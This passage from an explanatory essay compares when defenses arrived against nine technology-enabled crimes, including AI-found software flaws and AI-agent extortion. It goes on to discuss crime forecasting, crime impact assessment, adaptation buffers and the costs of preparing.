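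Schneier's claim about the model's ability is harder to settle. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend. But those benchmarks mostly measure how well a model builds exploits, and Schneier was talking about finding flaws. Mozilla's results suggest that Mythos Preview was also better than the older model at finding flaws, although they don't show whether Mozilla searched as hard with the older model.

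### Whether attackers exploit the new flaws

So far, the number of vulnerabilities known to be exploited has risen more slowly than the number disclosed. In one quarter of 2026, disclosed vulnerabilities rose 36 percent, while those on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities rose 10 percent. These figures come from the company Beazley Security, as summarized in Pixee's *The Edge Patch Window Just Collapsed* (2026).

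For example, suppose researchers disclosed 1,000 flaws in one quarter and attackers exploited 100 of them. In the next quarter, researchers would disclose 1,360 flaws and attackers would exploit 110, so the exploited share would fall from 10 percent to about 8 percent. Most of the additional flaws would not have led to any known attack.

This is mildly encouraging, but a single quarter is weak evidence. The figures predate the release of GLM-5.3 and October's surge in attacks, and a flaw appears on the list only after someone has noticed an attack. Beazley also sent its clients 40 percent more warnings about critical zero-days. The number of exploited flaws also doesn't show how many victims there were, since criminals can use one flaw against thousands of organizations.

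The growing number of patches could make people less safe if administrators can't keep up. Microsoft released a record 570 security fixes in July 2026, almost three times the previous record, set the month before, and attributed the increase to AI-assisted searches. Administrators have to work out which of those fixes are urgent.

Attackers can exploit old flaws as well as new ones. In August, the US government's cybersecurity agency gave federal agencies three days, instead of the usual 14, to fix a flaw in Ray, a tool for running AI programs. The flaw had been public for nine months, and attackers were already using it. The same month, attackers began exploiting a flaw in SAP's online-shop software three days after its patch came out.

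## What the early defenses had in common

SAP released its patch before the attacks began, but the defense came late for any organization that hadn't installed it by then. Most of the nine cases could likewise be called early or late depending on which date is used, so the table gives all five dates for each.

| Case | First credible warning | First working defense | First known criminal use | Wide deployment | Measured fall in harm |
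|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot-wired cars, Britain | Unknown | About 1990 | Probably 1960s | 2000 | From 1995, in Dutch data |
| Copied payment cards, United States | Unknown | Early 1990s, in France | Unknown | Between 2015 and 2022 | 2016, later reversed for debit cards |
| Ransomware with public keys | 1996 | Backups, by 1996 | 2006 | Unknown | None clear |
| Photocopied $100 notes | 1983 | 1991 | Mid-1980s | 1993 | From 1996, mostly for printed counterfeits |
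| Quantum attacks on web encryption | 1994 | By 2024 | None known | 2025 | No crime to measure |
| Forged internet addresses, Kaminsky's method | July 8, 2008 | 2000 | July 29, 2008 | Late July 2008 | None measured |
| Fraud with cloned voices | April 2017 | Calling back, before 2019 | March 2019 | Unknown | None measured |
| Extortion by AI agents | 2020 | Older network defenses | 2025 | Unknown | None measured |
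| Software flaws found with AI | April 2026 | 2025, in DARPA's contest | Probably May 2026 | Weeks for Firefox, not yet for most open-source flaws | None measured |

The best evidence that a defense reduced crime comes from the immobilizer, which was also one of the latest defenses to arrive. When a defense arrives early, there is no previous wave of crime to measure its effect against.

The next table calculates lead time and defense lag from these dates, then shows what happens if one chooses differently.

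| Case | Lead time | Defense lag | With other dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot-wired cars | None known | More than 30 years | About 10 years, counting from the first immobilizers on sale |
| Copied cards | Unknown | Positive, length unknown | At most 7 years, counting from the 2015 liability shift |
| Ransomware | 10 years | Unknown | The warning came 7 years late if the AIDS disk of 1989 was the first use |
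| $100 notes | A few years at most | About 8 years | Early, if only copying at scale counts |
| Web encryption | 32 years so far | Negative | Late for traffic that spies recorded before the change |
| Forged addresses | 3 weeks | About zero | 19 years late, if the forgeries of 1989 were the same crime |
| Cloned voices | 2 years | Unknown | Early, if it is enough for a defense to exist |
| Extortion by AI agents | 5 years | Unknown | 3 years' lead, if any attack with AI's help counts |
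| Flaws found with AI | 1 month | Probably negative for some Firefox flaws | 3 years' lead, counting from the start of DARPA's contest |

The 2008 address flaw changes most. It would be unfair to call its patch 19 years late, because Kaminsky's method was so much faster than earlier methods that it was a different threat.

Lead time also predicts little. Internet providers had three weeks' notice and did much better than ransomware victims, who had ten years'.

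In the winter of 1998–99, Grundy, Rogerson and Pease wrote in *Criminology and the crystal ball* that every innovation "invariably" goes through neglect, harvest and retrofit. Their example was plastic-framed windows, whose external beading let burglars in until makers redesigned it. Web encryption is a counterexample, since most of the traffic Cloudflare sees is already protected against quantum computers powerful enough to break older encryption, which nobody has built yet.

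### Five conditions

Five conditions might explain why some defenses came early. Someone gave a specific, credible warning. One party, or a few acting together, could change the product for everyone. That party bore the losses or had orders to act. The protection worked without effort from users, and there was enough time to deploy it. The last case in the table has two rows because its results differed so much.

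| Case | Warning | Can change it for everyone | Pays or must act | No user effort | Enough time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | No | New cars only | From 1998, in Europe | Yes | No | Late |
| Cards, United States | Yes | Partly | From 2015 | Mostly | Yes | Late |
| Ransomware | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Late |
| $100 notes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Early |
| Web encryption | Yes | Nearly | Partly | Yes | Yes, so far | Early |
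| Forged addresses | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Barely | Early |
| Cloned voices | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly | Late |
| Extortion by AI agents | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Late |
| AI-found flaws, Firefox | Yes | Yes | No | Nearly | Yes | Early for some flaws |
| AI-found flaws, open source | Yes | No | No | No | No | Mostly not in place |

Every early defense followed a warning, and a few organizations could deliver the defense to nearly everyone with little effort from users. But a warning isn't enough on its own. American banks could watch France use chip cards for more than 20 years before they switched.

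Of the possible common factors, having to bear the losses from an attack fits the early cases worst. Most of the companies that patched the address flaw in 2008 faced no direct losses, and neither did the software makers that agreed to block pictures of banknotes. Perhaps goodwill and reputation are enough when the fix is a cheap software change. Immobilizers cost 50 euros per car, and shops had to pay for the chip terminals they installed, so many firms waited until a rule gave them a reason to spend the money.

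Voice cloning is hard to classify for a different reason. The callback technically counts as an early defense, but it didn't help Arup, because every company has to adopt it separately.

Comparisons within a case are more persuasive than the table because fewer other factors differ. European and American carmakers could buy the same device, but far more cars had it where the law required it. American shops had the same chip technology before and after the liability shift. Firefox and the open-source projects received reports from the same AI model, but Firefox, which had paid staff and automatic updates, fixed its flaws faster.

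Nine hand-picked cases can't show how often defenses come early. Three were late and three at least partly early because somebody chose them that way. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and nine cases cover less than a third of those. Anyone scoring the cases already knows how most of them turned out, which makes it tempting to find a missing condition in every failure. The conditions are a reasonable checklist for a new threat, but they don't give the odds of success.

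### Official forecasts of crime

Governments have tried to get more warning by forecasting crime. In April 1999, Britain set up the Foresight Crime Prevention Panel for three years to consider how science and society might change crime over the next 20 years, according to a minister's answer in Parliament (Hansard, 2002). In *Turning the Corner* (2000), the panel predicted that technology would let individuals commit more far-reaching crimes, that crime would globalize faster than the police could handle, that electronic crime would keep growing and that proof of identity would become a main defense.

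Those predictions were good. The extortionist who used an AI agent against at least 17 organizations closely fits the first one. But the predictions didn't include a technique that a bank or carmaker could test, so they aren't credible warnings by the table's definition. The panel also suggested that property crime might fall while violent crime rose. Vehicle theft did fall, but it had been falling since 1993.

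The panel spent its last 15 months turning its recommendations into a framework for a national e-crime strategy and research projects. Ekblom reports that it also wanted more products to undergo "attack testing", as new cars already did at the insurers' laboratory at Thatcham.

A second Foresight project, published in 2004, looked 15 years ahead at cybercrime but missed a change that was happening as its researchers finished. They did most of their work in 2002 and 2003, when hackers mainly attacked famous websites to show off. Phishing and malware began to spread in late 2003, as criminals turned to robbing large numbers of people quietly. According to Foresight's *Cyber Trust and Crime Prevention Mid-Term Review* (2009), many contributors thought 15 years was too ambitious, and the general feeling was that even five would have been too long.

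Government departments had largely put the project aside after the first year. Few of the officials who had worked with it were still in the same jobs four years later, and most of their successors had never heard of it. No one from the financial sector helped develop it, although banks were an obvious target.

The review defends the project by arguing that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the change and that the project created a lasting network of experts. Research councils credited it with influencing about £60 million of funding. This is weak evidence of success, and it concerns research rather than crime. The figure includes indirect influence, and Foresight was reviewing its own work with answers from roughly 40 people.

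Even specific forecasts are hard to score. Grundy and her co-authors pointed out that the best forecast may prove wrong because people heed it and prevent the harm. They expected crime harvests from the Year 2000 computer bug and, unless governments managed it very carefully, from the introduction of the euro. If no harvest followed, either the precautions worked or the danger was small.

### Crime impact assessment

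While a forecast starts with changes in the outside world, a crime impact assessment starts with a change that an organization is planning and asks what crimes it might cause, much as an environmental assessment asks about pollution. Ekblom gives the example of a borough that introduces wheeled garbage bins. Within weeks, burglars are climbing on the bins to get over garden walls and hiding loot in them. Someone thinking like a thief might have noticed the problem before the council ordered the bins.

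Since 1998, British law has required local authorities in England and Wales to consider the effect of their decisions on crime. In *Definition of Final Crime Risk Assessment Mechanism*, Armitage, Clarke and colleagues (2006) complained that the government had still not extended this duty to its own departments or to private companies, although the Foresight panel had recommended it. Phone and laptop designers therefore had no legal duty to consider theft.

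Armitage and her co-authors wanted to assess electronic products while they were still prototypes. They asked insurers, consumer groups, police and manufacturers in ten European countries to rate 15 products for vulnerability and security, and turned the answers into checklists. They judged the vulnerability checklist good enough for provisional use. They rejected the security checklist because designers might add the listed features and stop thinking, and recommended that experts assess each product instead. The ratings were opinions rather than theft figures, so they don't show that the checklist can predict crime.

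The method's main weakness is that a product's appeal to thieves can change after the assessment. Television set-top boxes were small, light and likely to cost more than £100, so they looked ideal to steal. Then companies began giving them away and recovering the cost through subscriptions. Grundy and her co-authors had made a similar mistake when they predicted that digital television equipment would become highly desirable to thieves.

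One of those co-authors, Ken Pease, came closer in 2000. He and Richard Davis predicted that companies would give away equipment to sell services, making the equipment unattractive to steal. They were right about set-top boxes, but not about every device with a screen or a headphone socket. By early 2006, newspapers were reporting a surge in street robberies of iPod owners.

Armitage and colleagues reply that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. If an assessment exaggerates the risk, manufacturers may be annoyed and customers may take unnecessary precautions, but they think this "would surely be a risk worth taking." Their argument is plausible for a warning label but much less so for an expensive redesign.

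Legislators could use the same approach when a law might encourage crime, as a higher tobacco tax might encourage smuggling. *Initial Methodology for the Crime Proofing of New or Amended Legislation* (Savona, 2006) proposed a four-step assessment for European Union laws, in which the first step is to select the proposals that need assessing. That would avoid assessing every law, but someone would still have to recognize the risky ones.

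### Adaptation buffers

Unlike the Foresight panel, forecasters of AI-enabled crime can look at the most advanced models to see what criminals will probably be able to do next. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls the period before similar models become widely available an "adaptation buffer." Companies and governments can use it to prepare, with or without AI. Toner's examples include helping operators of critical infrastructure change their security practices and planning how to recover from a major attack.

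Toner developed the idea in response to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed tracking advanced chips, securing models and adding safeguards to keep dangerous abilities from malicious users. She accepts such measures as a way to gain time, but not as a permanent solution. The first model with a given ability may be extremely expensive, but the cost of matching it falls quickly. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, so that inspectors who began with a few enrichment plants would end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land.

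The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that even nuclear nonproliferation has required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Nonproliferation has been somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas AI models can spread as files.

The most serious problem with relying on buffers is that they may be too short. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best models, depending on the ability. According to SC Magazine UK's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. The first open-weight model to match Mythos at finding flaws arrived in less than five months.

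Of the earlier defenses, only those like the 2008 patch and Firefox's updates, which a few organizations could send to everyone, would have reached most people within five months. Half of all $100 notes took about two years to change over, and half of all cars took eight years or more. Toner acknowledges that a buffer may be too short, and that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation better at hacking, leaving no buffer at all.

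She proposes two ways to lengthen it. Companies can delay the wide release of a dangerous ability, and researchers can get better at predicting it, so that preparations begin before the first model with that ability arrives. Better prediction is more promising for defenses that take a long time to build, because a hospital can start separating its networks without knowing which model will be used to attack it.

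### Adapting society to AI

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to decide what those preparations should be. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI ability without changing the ability or who has it. If a criminal tries to steal a company's secrets using deceptive emails written by AI, the company can make the attempt harder by hiding its employees' contact details, which the paper calls avoidance. Training employees and requiring approval to open sensitive files are defenses, because they make the attempt less likely to succeed. If the thief gets in anyway, the company can still have a remedy, such as false documents placed among the real ones to make the stolen files less useful.

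Remedies don't fit neatly into the five dates, which are based on the idea that protection stops a crime. Fideuram's controls failed to stop the fraud but helped recover more than half of the money. Britain's refund rule likewise protects victims after their bank has let the payment through.

Bernardi and his co-authors recommend a continuous cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response, puts it into practice and measures the result. They present DARPA's AI contest as an example of acting on early information. But people often know what to do and don't do it. Measures against smoking came decades after its dangers were widely understood, and many companies still don't test their backups. Bernardi and his colleagues attribute such failures to poor communication, weak institutions and a lack of international coordination, and recommend funding organizations to do the work.

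Another objection is that adaptation lets AI companies create a danger and leaves everyone else to pay for the protection. The paper answers that restrictions on AI can't provide enough protection on their own. Training GPT-3, an early language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 did. To enforce restrictions, governments would have to supervise ever smaller developers. This is a good argument that adaptation is necessary, but it doesn't settle who should pay for it, which mattered a great deal for payment cards.

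The idea has gained official support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* made societal resilience one of its four main research areas, and Britain's AI Security Institute has started a program on it, according to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026). But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that AI's abilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect. A government that waits for good evidence may use up the buffer before it acts.

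### Earlier access for defenders

Bernardi and his co-authors also recommended giving defenders the best AI systems first, as Project Glasswing later did on a large scale. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, doubts that restricting access can still work. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States and Britain, issued a warning. Uren interprets it as a sign that the agencies no longer think anyone can limit these abilities to well-meaning users.

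Early access also does little directly for smaller companies. At least one in five cyber incidents in 2025 hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees, according to Verizon figures in Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026). Many of these companies can't afford to keep up with new threats. About a quarter of the attacks on them exploited a software vulnerability, so even perfect patching would not have stopped most of the attacks.

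Supporters can reply, as Anthropic has, that patches from large software makers protect everyone who installs them. Small companies still need the older defenses against other attacks, and they may be able to buy help that doesn't rely on the most advanced models. Axios reports that the security company Aisle combines commercial models with open ones trained on its own expertise, and finds flaws at a fraction of the usual cost.

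Releasing a model openly would give more defenders access to it at once. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that this reduces risk only if defenders adapt faster than open models improve and spread to attackers. A release could therefore be acceptable in a well-prepared country but dangerous in a badly prepared one, and a downloadable model is available in both.

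### The costs of preparing

Whether false alarms are worth tolerating depends on how common they are. Suppose a government receives ten credible warnings, and preparing for each costs $10 million and would prevent $60 million in losses if the threat is real. Preparing for all ten costs $100 million. If two of the threats are real, this prevents $120 million in losses. If only one is real, it prevents $60 million, for a net loss of $40 million. Preparing is worth the money if more than one warning in six is right, but nobody knows the proportion for technology-enabled crime.

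Spending in stages reduces the cost of a mistake. A government can pay for research first and postpone an expensive redesign until the danger is clearer. The United States did this with its banknotes, but the public then waited 11 years for the recommended watermark.

Restrictions also limit people who have done nothing wrong. Photoshop's banknote detector can block a lawful illustration. More seriously, Bernardi and his co-authors point out that removing knowledge of viruses from an AI system might hinder not only a bioterrorist but also students and scientists trying to fight disease. Lost research is easy to overlook because nobody reports it as they would a crime.

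Some preparations are useful even if the forecast is wrong. Backups also protect against failed disks, and the new encryption standards turned out to be needed for reasons besides the threat from quantum computers. A defense that works only against one predicted crime, such as a lock for a set-top box, is worth its cost only if the forecast is much more reliable.
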